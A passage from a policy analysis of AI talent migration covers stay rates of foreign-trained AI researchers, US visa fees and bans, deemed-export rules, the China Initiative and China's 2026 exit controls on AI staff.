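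CSET worried more about the future than the present. It pointed out that the American share of funding deals for AI startups had fallen from over 70% in 2013 to 40% in 2018. Three times as many American universities reported in 2018 as in 2016 that foreign applicants were turning down places because they preferred to study at home or in another country. Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019) quoted the report's warning that even a temporary rise in other countries' attractiveness could have "long-term and potentially irreversible consequences". The reasoning is presumably that researchers want to work near each other, so a place that loses some of them becomes less attractive to the rest.

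This is plausible, but CSET's own data did not show it happening. The high stay rates could support either leaving immigration policy mostly alone or reforming it. Someone who wanted few changes could say the system was working. CSET argued that the United States had long been able to make up for bad immigration rules with its lead in science, but could not count on this once it had serious competitors.

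The report recommended that Congress write OPT into law, create a direct route from study to work and a visa for entrepreneurs, and shorten the path to permanent residency, for example by lifting the numerical caps for graduates in demand. It also accepted that some foreign researchers might pass technology to their governments. To address this, it proposed a task force to coordinate federal agencies, more use of public sources to track foreign recruitment programmes, and closer work with allies. CSET thought efforts to stop transfers of a technology as widespread as AI would almost certainly fail without those allies.

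### Why researchers said they would move

Stay rates don't show why people stay or leave, so Aiken and colleagues emailed a survey to 2,325 recent AI PhD graduates of 20 leading American programmes. Between November 2019 and January 2020, 254 of them (11%) completed it. Of these, 211 worked in the United States and 43 had left the country.

Among the leavers, 60% said that job opportunities abroad were extremely relevant to their decision, 57% said the same of family, and a third said the same of the American immigration system. When people could give reasons in their own words, 23% brought up immigration. The sample was only 43 people, but the results suggest that easier visas would have kept some of the leavers, though not most. Aiken and colleagues concluded that some people would leave whatever the rules were.

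Of the non-citizens working in the United States, 60% reported significant difficulties with its immigration system, compared with 12% of non-citizens working in other countries (about 3 of 24). More than three-quarters of those with difficulties said the experience made them more likely to leave. For 44%, the difficulties involved a visa for a spouse or another family member. A country may lose researchers if it does not let their spouses work.

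In 2019, Zwetsloot and colleagues surveyed a wider group of 524 conference authors (a 17% response rate). They asked which countries respondents had a greater than 25% chance of moving to within three years, and whether visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good AI research where they already lived.

| Country | Non-residents with a greater than 25% chance of moving there | Residents who called visa problems serious |
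|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 44% |
| Canada | 28% | 29% |
| Switzerland | 25% | 10–18% |
| France | 16% | 10–18% |

The most popular destinations also drew the most complaints, but their rules weren't necessarily the worst. When more foreigners want to enter a country, more of them will be disappointed, and residents will have more colleagues with visa trouble. Canada had one of the fastest systems for skilled workers, yet three in ten researchers there still thought visas were a serious problem for AI research, though only 22 people from Canada answered the survey.

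When choosing where to move, 91% of respondents cared about professional opportunities, 79% about lifestyle and culture, 66% about the political climate and 60% about personal relations. Fewer (47%) mentioned how easy it was to immigrate. This fits CSET's finding that people with the worst visa problems stayed most often. Strict immigration rules can keep out researchers who want to come, but relaxing the rules doesn't make a country more attractive to those who don't.

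China appealed mainly to people from China, and 53% of respondents with a first degree from a Chinese university said they might move there. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought its obstacles to attracting researchers might be more professional, cultural and political than legal. They cited a 2012 survey of 2,314 readers of the journal Nature, in which over 60% expected China to be doing the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would relocate there.

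Surveys like these do not reliably predict what researchers will do. Someone who sees a 26% chance of moving to Canada will probably stay, but counts the same as someone who is certain to go. In the United States, 63% of researchers named at least one country to which they might move within three years, but most of them cannot have left, because that would have severely damaged the country's AI industry. The survey also took place in September and October 2019, months before the pandemic closed borders and a June 2020 executive order suspended new H-1B visas.

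Another problem is that CSET's career data and its survey of PhDs covered only people who had already chosen the United States, obtained a visa and finished a degree. They excluded students abroad who never applied because the process looked too uncertain. They may also have missed some graduates who left the country. Aiken and colleagues found that only 1% of the graduates whose email addresses they located worked in China, compared with 17% of those whose addresses they did not locate.

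### Canada, Britain and China compete

Huang and Arnold compared the US immigration system with those of the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Australia. Within the previous five years, all four had made major changes to attract people in AI and other technical fields, while the United States had made none. Canada had no cap on work permits, accepted applications all year and could issue a permit in as little as two weeks, whereas an American employer who missed the spring lottery had to wait a year. None of the four countries limited permanent residency by country of origin, so an Indian engineer who qualified in Canada did not have to wait behind other Indian applicants.

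Canada also combined easier entry with research funding. Its 2017 national AI strategy explicitly aimed to increase the number of outstanding AI researchers in the country, and it brought well-known people to Canadian universities and institutes. The United Kingdom introduced a points-based immigration system in 2020, which ministers hoped would bring in more highly skilled workers. France had created the French Tech Ticket and the French Tech Visa for startups a few years earlier.

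All four countries had some kind of visa for entrepreneurs, but Huang and Arnold judged that these had largely failed. Some set vague or unrealistic tests of business success, and others took too long. They still wanted the United States to create one that avoided these mistakes. They also conceded that data on the other reforms was scarce, and that immigration trends alone were unlikely to end the American advantage soon.

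China focused on recruiting its own emigrants. The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered scientists abroad generous pay and research funding to work in China, and most of its recruits were ethnically Chinese. After the government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, state and Communist Party bodies ran many more programmes to recruit people at home and overseas. *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025), a set of proposals from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, contrasts a later programme called Qiming with the US approach of relying mostly on universities to attract people.

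Competition with China also shaped the American debate. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018 to advise on AI and defence, called immigration reform a matter of national security. In its final report, in March 2021, it proposed giving a green card to every foreign student who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, doubling the number of employment-based green cards from about 140,000 a year, and creating new visas for entrepreneurs and for experts in emerging technologies. *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2021), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, made the same case, arguing in its subtitle that the United States would "not stay ahead of China" without such reforms.

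Congress came fairly close to acting on this advice. In February 2022 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have exempted foreigners with STEM doctorates from the green card caps. Negotiators dropped the provision before the CHIPS and Science Act became law that August, so the Indian student who graduated in 2019 was still waiting for a green card.

### Who had stayed by 2025

MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019 included 100 people with first degrees from Chinese institutions who were then at American institutions. In December 2025, Sheehan and Zhuang checked where those 100 people were. They found that 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three worked elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

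With only 100 people in the sample, the true figure for the whole group could reasonably be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. And if Sheehan and Zhuang kept MacroPolo's headquarters rule, someone who moved to an American company's laboratory in Beijing would still count among the 87. The result is still impressive, because the six years included a pandemic, long visa delays and a series of federal prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists, many of which failed. Chinese AI companies also approached the frontier in that period, so an ambitious researcher no longer had to go abroad to do leading work.

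The ten out of a hundred who went to China mattered more than a stay rate suggests, because the rate counts every researcher equally. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University and took his PhD at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, which has raised over a billion dollars and makes the Kimi models, some of the best that anyone can download and run.

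Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, tracked people who received American STEM doctorates between 1980 and 2019 by linking their dissertations to their later publications, and used author addresses to infer when they moved abroad. About 10% left within five years and 25% within 15. For AI, the 15-year figure was between 20% and 30%.

These rates cover all graduates, including Americans, who are less likely to emigrate. Shvadron and colleagues note that the 15-year rate was about half the share of foreign nationals among the graduates. If only foreign graduates had left, about half of them would have gone within 15 years, but the true proportion must be lower because some Americans leave too. This estimate is still much less reassuring than CSET's five-year figures, which CSET had expected to hold up well over longer periods.

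The method probably exaggerates departures somewhat, because it can follow only people who keep publishing. Someone who joins an American company and stops writing papers drops out of the data. A different source gives higher stay rates. CSET found that in February 2017 about 90% of Chinese and 87% of Indian nationals who had completed American STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States, compared with 66% of graduates of other foreign nationalities. Many of the people counted had graduated recently and had not had much time to leave.

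The two studies agree more closely on where leavers go. In the most recent classes that Shvadron and colleagues could follow, about half of those who left within five years went to Asia, and 40% of those who went to East and South Asia chose China. Roughly one in five leavers therefore went to China, which is close to CSET's estimate for AI in 2019.

Stay rates are also much lower outside doctoral programmes. O'Brien, of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that 41% of all international graduates remained in the United States long term. About three-quarters of PhD graduates stayed, compared with half of master's graduates and less than a fifth of bachelor's graduates. The studies of elite researchers had looked at the doctoral level, where stay rates were highest.

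A high stay rate also becomes less valuable if fewer people arrive. If 1,000 researchers come and 90% stay, the country gains 900. If only 500 come, it gains 450, but the stay rate doesn't show the drop. Sheehan and Zhuang thought something like this might be happening with China. In 2019, 56% of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked or studied at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. By 2022, more of them were choosing to stay in China throughout, though the published data did not include a comparable percentage.

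### The fees of 2025 and 2026

American policy then moved in the opposite direction from what CSET and the commission had recommended. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026 (NPR, *Federal judge strikes down Trump's $100K fee on new H-1B visas*, 2026), and in July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026).

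The administration tried another route in August, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a regulation that would charge $103,265 for every H-1B application that counts towards the annual cap (DHS, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). DHS said the money would help pay for running the immigration system. In September the president extended the original fee for another year, until September 2027, even though the courts had blocked it (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). A separate executive order called for closer scrutiny of employers who hire foreign workers (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).

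In October, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging universities $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. DHS wanted to reduce fraud and protect American workers, and expected the fee to make universities choosier about whom they recommended. Alonso (2026) reported in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* that dozens of universities told DHS they could not afford the fee. They warned that passing it on to students would create a "pay-to-play" system. In November 2026 the fee was still a proposal.

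If both proposals took effect, the fees for someone following the Indian student's path would total at least $173,265 before anyone applied for her green card. A leading AI company could easily pay its share. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* identified 1,043 AI workers among H-1B holders in fiscal year 2024, based on their job titles and employers. Paying $103,265 for each would cost about $108 million, less than 0.2% of the $80 billion that Microsoft alone planned to spend on AI data centres in one year. For a startup with ten employees, the fee for one hire could be a serious obstacle. Universities would not pay the H-1B fee, because their applications fall outside the cap, but the OPT fee would affect them directly. Together the fees would probably push foreign researchers further towards the big companies, where CSET had already found them concentrated.

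*Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2025) lists other changes from 2025, including new limits on how long student status lasts and an H-1B selection process that would favour workers later in their careers. It also considers what would happen if American universities permanently graduated a third fewer foreign STEM students. It is too early to measure the effect of these policies on AI. Most evidence on who stayed comes from people who arrived years before the policies, and a student deterred from coming in 2026 would not have finished a PhD until the early 2030s.

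### Moving researchers around the world

The measures in this debate would all change where AI researchers work without limiting what AI developers can do. Migration may even increase the total amount of AI research, because researchers tend to move to places where they can get more done.

The production function used earlier to compare talent with compute can roughly illustrate what happens when researchers move between countries. Assume that each country's progress equals the square root of the product of its talent and compute. Two countries each have 1 unit of talent, but the first has 4 units of compute and the second has 1. The first makes 2 units of progress and the second makes 1, for a total of 3. If a fifth of the second country's researchers move to the first, the first country's progress rises to about 2.19 and the second's falls to about 0.89. The first country then makes almost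 2.5 times as much progress as the second, up from 2 times, and total progress rises by about 3%. The move therefore helps a government that wants to stay ahead, but works against the goal of slowing AI development everywhere.

A country can also recruit researchers to weaken a rival. IFP proposed a "Project Paperclip 2.0", named after the post-war recruitment of German specialists, in which the Department of Defense would identify the world's best AI researchers, possibly including people at Chinese laboratories who would be useful to hire away. IFP also pointed to a 1992 American law that offered visas to former Soviet weapons scientists, partly to keep them from working for hostile states. That law was closer to non-proliferation, because the scientists were supposed to stop making weapons for anyone dangerous, whereas an AI researcher recruited from a Chinese laboratory would presumably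 continue building AI.

China could also replace many of the people it lost. Over half of the authors at NeurIPS 2025 had first degrees from China, so American recruiters would have to keep hiring researchers faster than Chinese universities could train them. Those recruits would also be free to return to China for a better offer, as Yang did.

Making immigration harder would not limit AI development. Shvadron and colleagues mention evidence that companies which cannot find enough skilled people at home move operations to places that have them. A laboratory that cannot get a visa for a researcher may employ her on the same project in Toronto or London. Scientists who emigrate can also still benefit the country they left. After US-trained scientists emigrated, American organisations accounted for half of the patent citations to their later work, down from about 70% for their earlier work.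 The new host country's share rose only from 2% to 10%.

Immigration could still affect the governance of AI indirectly. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggested that researchers' decisions about where to work might influence how countries approach the safe use of AI. If most leading researchers lived in one country, strict rules for AI laboratories there would cover more of the world's research. But the rules, rather than immigration policy, would limit the research, and they would also give laboratories and their staff a reason to leave.

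## Visa bans, screening and exit controls as ways to deny talent

A government can also use its borders to deny expertise to a rival. It can refuse entry to the rival's students and researchers to keep them from learning from the work of its laboratories, or it can stop its own researchers from leaving so that they can't work for anyone else. The United States has relied mainly on entry restrictions since the Cold War. In 2026 China extended exit controls to leading AI staff at private companies.

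A student who is refused entry to the United States often remains available to the rival. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) puts the share of Chinese citizens who stay in the United States after earning a doctorate there in science or engineering at about 87%. At that rate, turning away 100 future doctoral students would deny China roughly 13 people who would have returned with American training, but it would also leave China with up to 87 who would otherwise have worked in the United States. Those people might be less skilled without the American doctorate, and some would go to Britain or Canada instead. Even so, a ban benefits the United States only if the knowledge it keeps from China is worth more than the work of the people the United States gives up.

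| Measure | Legal basis | Who is covered | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa refusal over technology transfer | US Immigration and Nationality Act, section 212(a)(3)(A) | Applicants whom an officer reasonably believes will break export law | Hide the plan, or form it after arriving |
| Visa ban by university and field | Section 212(f) of the same act, through a 2020 proclamation | Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain ties | Use another type of visa, or study in another country |
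| Deemed-export licence | US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and export regulations | Foreign nationals in the United States who would see controlled technology | Learn from published research, which is exempt |
| Limits on foreign recruitment | US disclosure rules for federal grants, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Researchers with federal funding | Give up the funding, or move abroad |
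| Exit control | Chinese State Council rules in force since September 2026, and unpublished instructions | Chinese citizens, including leading AI staff and some relatives | Leave early, before becoming important |

### What American law allowed

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a GovAI report that Dafoe co-wrote, is the fullest pre-2023 survey of the American tools. It covers ten ways the US government could use existing law to influence AI for national security reasons, and ranks them by how likely the government was to use them. Visa vetting ranked fourth, after federal research funding, restrictions on foreign investment, and export controls. The government already used visa vetting to a limited extent, and Fischer and colleagues thought further use was plausible.

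American officials began screening visa applicants for technology theft during the Cold War, with separate procedures for Soviet, Chinese and Vietnamese citizens. Since 1998 they have used a programme called Visas Mantis, in which a consular officer compares the applicant's plans with the Technology Alert List, a classified list of sensitive fields. A 2002 version that leaked online included artificial intelligence, pattern recognition and neural networks, so officials had marked the field as sensitive a decade before the deep learning boom. Applicants from China, Russia, India and Israel are among those especially likely to have difficulty.

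The officer can refuse a visa on "reasonable ground to believe" that the applicant will break laws against exporting technology or sensitive information. The government does not have to prove this in court, and it does not publish how often officers use the list to refuse visas. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the screening catches spies or how many harmless students it excludes.

Fischer and colleagues thought that vetting might work particularly well against the transfer of tacit knowledge. They cited the chip industry. Taiwan built its own with help from people who had earned PhDs at American universities, and Chinese companies later hired more than 3,000 semiconductor engineers from Taiwan. But they noted that most large-scale transfers of data and intellectual property happen through hacking, investments and acquisitions rather than through individuals, so stricter visa vetting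 would not prevent them.

None of the ten tools that Fischer and colleagues reviewed was an exit control. The one that came closest to giving the government power over American researchers was a reserve of industry experts who can fill government posts in an emergency, under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Joining the reserve is voluntary, and Fischer and colleagues expected anti-military feeling in the field to keep most leading AI researchers out. Other tools restricted information instead of people. For example, the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but AI researchers usually put their results online almost at once. The review left out wartime powers and new laws that Congress might pass, so a much more frightened government could have gone further.

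### When teaching a foreigner is an export

American export law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A conversation in a California office can therefore count as an export to China. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this "deemed export" rule for decades, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

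The rule requires a licence only for sharing technology that the government has put on a control list. It exempts published work, ordinary university courses and basic research that the researchers intend to publish, so a Chinese student in the 2010s could legally learn most of the field from papers and lectures. Permanent residents are also exempt. Because of the long queues for green cards, an Indian or Chinese researcher may remain subject to the rule for many years after a German colleague has become exempt.

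In November 2018 the Commerce Department considered applying export controls to much more of AI. It asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology, and the AI category included neural networks and deep learning, computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation. If the department had controlled everything on the list, a company might have needed a licence before showing a Chinese engineer its unpublished code for routine image recognition.

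The department received 245 comments, many from researchers and companies who said the controls would obstruct hiring and the exchange of ideas. A White House official soon indicated that the final list would be much shorter. As of March 2021, Fischer and colleagues could report only one new control on AI software, which covered the analysis of geospatial imagery. The department had the legal power to restrict who could work on AI but hardly used it, apparently because a broad rule would have done so much damage in the United States.

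Where the rule applies, an employer must request a separate licence for each foreign national and submit the person's résumé, which officials check for the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technologies without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

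In June 2026 the government applied the same legal idea to finished AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone and barred its foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

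The immediate cause was a security worry rather than a wish to control researchers. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way past the models' safeguards (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Rasser considers the legal basis shaky because software that a foreigner uses on an American server never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued. However, Just Security relays a report that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American laboratories from the most advanced models. Industry objected, and that month's executive order on AI did not include the proposal.

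Such a bar would be a powerful way to deny expertise, but a laboratory could lose the use of a large part of its staff at once. CSET found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. The bar would affect fewer than 70%, because some of them are now citizens or permanent residents. Just Security recommends graded vetting instead. Most employees would need only a basic check, while the few who could copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) would face close scrutiny of their finances and foreign contacts. This would protect particular secrets, but a researcher who changed countries would still take her general skill with her.

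### The 2020 proclamation on Chinese graduate students

On 29 May 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of many Chinese graduate students and researchers under section 212(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a president keep out foreigners whose entry would harm American interests. *Proclamation 10043* (Federal Register, 2020) covers Chinese citizens seeking student or exchange visas who have ever studied at, worked for or done research for an organisation that "implements or supports" China's strategy of military-civil fusion, or who currently receive funding from one. It defines this strategy as acquiring foreign technology and diverting it to China's armed forces. Undergraduates, permanent residents and spouses of Americans are exempt, as is anyone in a field that would not contribute to the strategy.

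The proclamation could bar applicants for holding a degree from certain universities, whereas the older Visas Mantis screening required an officer to have some reason to think that a particular applicant would break export law. American Action Forum's *The Immigration Suspension Impacting Chinese International Students* called the policy possibly redundant, since export controls and Visas Mantis already protected university research. The State Department, however, considered its existing powers inadequate and had told Congress so in 2018.

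The government did not publish a list of the universities or fields the policy would cover, probably so that China could not work around the policy. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) therefore assumed that it would cover 11 civilian universities on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a register of organisations that face strict export rules. Seven of these, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", have long-standing ties to the Chinese military. They also assumed that the policy would cover all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, because the technologies in Chinese plans for military-civil fusion were so varied.

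Zwetsloot and colleagues then added up the universities' own employment reports, which record what graduates do next. Seven of the 11 universities gave the number who went on to study in the United States. For the other four, they assumed that 32% of all graduates who went abroad did so, the average where the figure was known. The total for 2019 was 2,847. This left out people who had worked for a few years first or who could be refused because of a former employer, so they suggested, with low confidence, a range of 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. The range also includes students who would never apply because they expected a refusal.

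The policy would block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students, equal to between 16% and 27% of the roughly 18,700 who started American graduate programmes in science and technology each year. Officials described the effect as tiny because they measured it as about 1% of the 370,000 Chinese students in the country, most of whom were undergraduates, had already arrived, or were in other subjects.

The proclamation was probably not well aimed at people who might become elite AI researchers. Zwetsloot and colleagues inferred that about three-quarters of the students affected wanted to take master's degrees. Of the 5,624 Chinese citizens who completed American doctorates in 2017 after a first degree in China, only 546, or 10%, came from the 11 universities. Tsinghua and Peking universities were not on the list, although some people wanted to add them. A Chinese agency that wanted to place someone in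 an American AI laboratory could have picked a Tsinghua graduate or used an H-1B work visa, since the proclamation applied only to student and exchange visas.

The policy also affected people who had nearly finished their training. The PIE News described a student in the fifth year of a PhD on AI in transportation who visited her family in China and could not get a visa to return. She had been in the United States since 2018 and had done most of her training there, so keeping her out meant that China, rather than the United States, benefited from it.

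By autumn 2020 the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas under the proclamation. The Biden administration kept enforcing it, according to Law and Border, an immigration law firm's website.

### The China Initiative and foreign recruitment

The United States also tried to stop researchers who already lived there from helping China. In November 2018 the Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a programme of investigations into economic espionage. Many of its academic cases concerned disclosure rather than spying. Scientists who apply for federal grants must disclose foreign jobs and funding, and prosecutors charged some with hiding their links to Chinese institutions, including recruitment programmes such as Thousand Talents.

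Under disclosure rules, a scientist may still work for a Chinese university, but hiding the work is a crime and reporting it is embarrassing. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 went further by directing federal research agencies to make applicants certify that they did not belong to a "malign" foreign recruitment programme. Neither measure has much effect on someone at a private AI company with no federal grant, or on someone who accepts the foreign offer and emigrates.

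US authorities openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen, according to Xie and colleagues. The Wire China, drawing on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, counted some 20 academics indicted in the programme's first three years, only one of them charged with stealing secrets. In the best-known failure, Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later, but by then his research group had broken up.

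Several guilty verdicts under the China Initiative involved clear economic espionage or technology theft, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). A jury also convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to the FBI about his Chinese ties. Emily Weinstein of CSET argued that the Justice Department should separate research integrity cases from espionage cases, because treating Lieber's offence as a kind of spying confused the two. The department dropped the programme's name in early 2022, although Xie and colleagues say that much of the work continued.

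The programme's effect on scientists who were not prosecuted may have mattered more than the prosecutions. Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for them, most often because they feared legal trouble over mistakes on a form. Engineers and computer scientists were particularly likely to say this. Yet 89% of those surveyed wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

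Xie and colleagues warned that the survey probably exaggerates the harm. It was not a random sample, and frightened or angry people may have been more willing to answer. Respondents who thought about leaving did not necessarily leave. They also had reasons for distress besides the China Initiative, since 83% had been insulted outside work in the year before the survey, during a pandemic that many Americans blamed on China.

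Xie and colleagues also used author addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to track scientists who moved back to China. The number of junior scientists returning each year was already four to five times its 2005–2010 average by 2018, and five to six times in most fields by 2021. Returns rose faster after the programme began, but they had been climbing for years as Chinese salaries and laboratories improved. Returnees were still a very small share of Chinese scientists in the United States.

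A small share can include important people. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A widely shared article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending such people home. It is unclear whether Zhu would have stayed without the China Initiative, but a policy meant to keep expertise from China should at least not give experts another reason to move there.

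### Whether the measures were worth their cost

CSET's *Immigration Policy and AI*, from September 2019, was an early criticism of the immigration side of this effort. It accepted that technology theft was a serious threat and that foreigners were sometimes responsible, but called immigration policy "too blunt an instrument" for countering it. It also judged that "extreme vetting" was clearly and seriously harming the American AI sector. Vetting made visas slower and less predictable, frightened students, and interrupted research. The benefits were uncertain, and CSET conceded that it could not conclude the measures had failed because much of the evidence was secret.

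As part of its argument, CSET quoted a veteran of the intelligence services who thought it unlikely that even 1% of the 360,000 Chinese students and scholars in the United States were involved in technology theft. If exactly 1% were, or 3,600 people, a very good screening process that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would catch 3,240 thieves and flag 17,820 innocent people, more than five for every thief caught. Real screening is surely less accurate. The veteran added that few scholars arrive planning to steal anything and that the technology often hasn't been invented yet, so an interview at the consulate comes too early to detect an intention to steal it.

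CSET's evidence of harm was weaker than its wording suggests. The harm was plausible in 2019, but nobody had measured it. CSET's discussion of vetting gave no estimate of how many researchers the measures had driven away, and one of its most vivid examples, an Indian machine learning specialist who chose Toronto over New York, was put off by the ordinary H-1B process. The stay rates CSET published three months later had not fallen.

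Part of the security case came from the same think tank in the same month. *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) described broad, deeply rooted and decades-old Chinese programmes for obtaining technology from abroad through recruitment, joint research, investment and many other channels. In CSET's published summary, Hannas and Chang judged that the main practices behind transfers of AI were not illegal, and that many, possibly most, went unmonitored and unknown outside China.

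This weakens the veteran's argument. He inferred that theft was rare partly from the small number of court cases, but legal transfers never lead to court cases. A professor who spends every summer advising a laboratory in Beijing may pass on more useful skill than someone who steals files. But prosecutors can't act against the professor, and visa officers have little power over anyone who is already an American citizen.

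Hannas and Chang had low confidence that any mix of persuasion and penalties would make China give up these practices. Their five proposals, which CSET listed in its announcement, still included more immigration by people with AI skills, along with better data on transfers and clearer standards for judging them. Even analysts who took the threat very seriously wanted more foreign researchers to come, and the disagreement was mostly about how to screen them.

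Later writers have largely kept to this middle ground. Carnegie Endowment's *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* accepted that some of the restrictions addressed legitimate concerns, but argued that together they risked needless damage to American science. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank, Simon (2026) argues that the United States has gained greatly by attracting Chinese students and keeping many of them during their most productive years. Simon still wants tighter controls in areas with military uses, but this advice is hard to apply to AI. The same methods serve civilian and military purposes, so officials can justify drawing the line almost anywhere.

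### American restrictions since 2025

In Trump's second term the restrictions became much broader. The administration announced that it would revoke the visas of Chinese students with connections to the Communist Party or in "critical fields", without defining either. The Niskanen Center's *How Will Revoking Chinese Student Visas Actually Work* estimated that this could affect over 150,000 students, more than half of the 283,025 Chinese and Hong Kong students in the country and far more than the 3,000 to 5,000 a year affected under the 2020 proclamation. The estimate doesn't count actual revocations, but students deciding whether to study in the United States still have to consider the risk of losing their visas.

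A separate proclamation of December 2025, again based on section 212(f), widened an earlier ban on travellers from a list of countries. From 1 January 2026, nationals of countries under full suspension could not enter even on student or exchange visas, according to Stony Brook University's *Presidential Proclamation*, a notice to its students. The ban would exclude talented machine learning students from those countries, but it was a poor way to deny skill to a technological rival because it did not select people by what they knew. The reasons given in the Federal Register (2025) concern terrorism, other threats, and foreign governments that supply too little information for vetting, not AI.

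### China's exit controls

China has come closer than any other country to treating AI researchers as a strategic material. It has long restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies, according to the Korean news report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). In early 2026 the authorities extended similar limits to leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, requiring them to get official approval before going abroad.

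Much of what outsiders know about the exit controls comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. On 28 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government had extended the controls to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip company executives whose businesses it considers critical to national security, as summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). These relatives now need permission even for a short trip abroad. Officials had already informed several specialists and plan to add more people to the list over time.

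Extending exit controls to families makes practical sense for the government. An engineer allowed to attend a conference in Singapore could decide not to come back, and would find it much easier to stay if his wife and children were with him. If they are in Hangzhou and need permission to join him, he will probably return.

The public part of the system is a set of rules on leaving and entering the country, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July and which took effect on 15 September. The rules let officials stop citizens from leaving for endangering China's "industrial or technological security" or breaking its regulations on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who engage in illegal activities abroad can face a ban of six months to three years from the day they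 return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that such terms are vague and easy to adjust, and that outsiders will learn how China applies them only from actual cases.

These rules provide for bans on people whom officials consider a threat or an offender, whereas the approval system applies to people who have done nothing wrong, solely because they are valuable. Few democracies could easily copy the approval system. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, gives everyone the right to leave any country. It allows exceptions for national security, but a government would struggle to show that it needed to stop an engineer's child from leaving.

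Fear of losing technology and staff grew after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the deal. An acquisition can move a whole team at once, along with shared habits and experience that no single member has, so reversing the deal probably protected more tacit knowledge than stopping a few individuals at the airport would have.

China can evidently restrict the movement of top AI researchers, at least its own citizens, although the counts of elite researchers suggested this would be difficult. Officials can ask DeepSeek which people matter, without an academic definition of talent or a conference database, and the company has good reason to answer. They also control passports and the border. Isolating the physicists at Los Alamos during the war took a guarded site in the desert, but a list of names and a permission form may be enough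 to restrict AI staff who live at home and work in ordinary offices.

The controls leave large gaps, however. China is holding on to its researchers, but companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release much of their work as models that anyone can download. That leaves the skill of making the next model for the controls to protect. In June 2026, Li, an expert at the RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, made this point about the wider tightening of borders: "What stops moving is the tacit layer" (ChinaTechNews, *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, 2026). But a researcher who cannot travel can still talk to foreign colleagues by video, and some tacit knowledge will pass that way.

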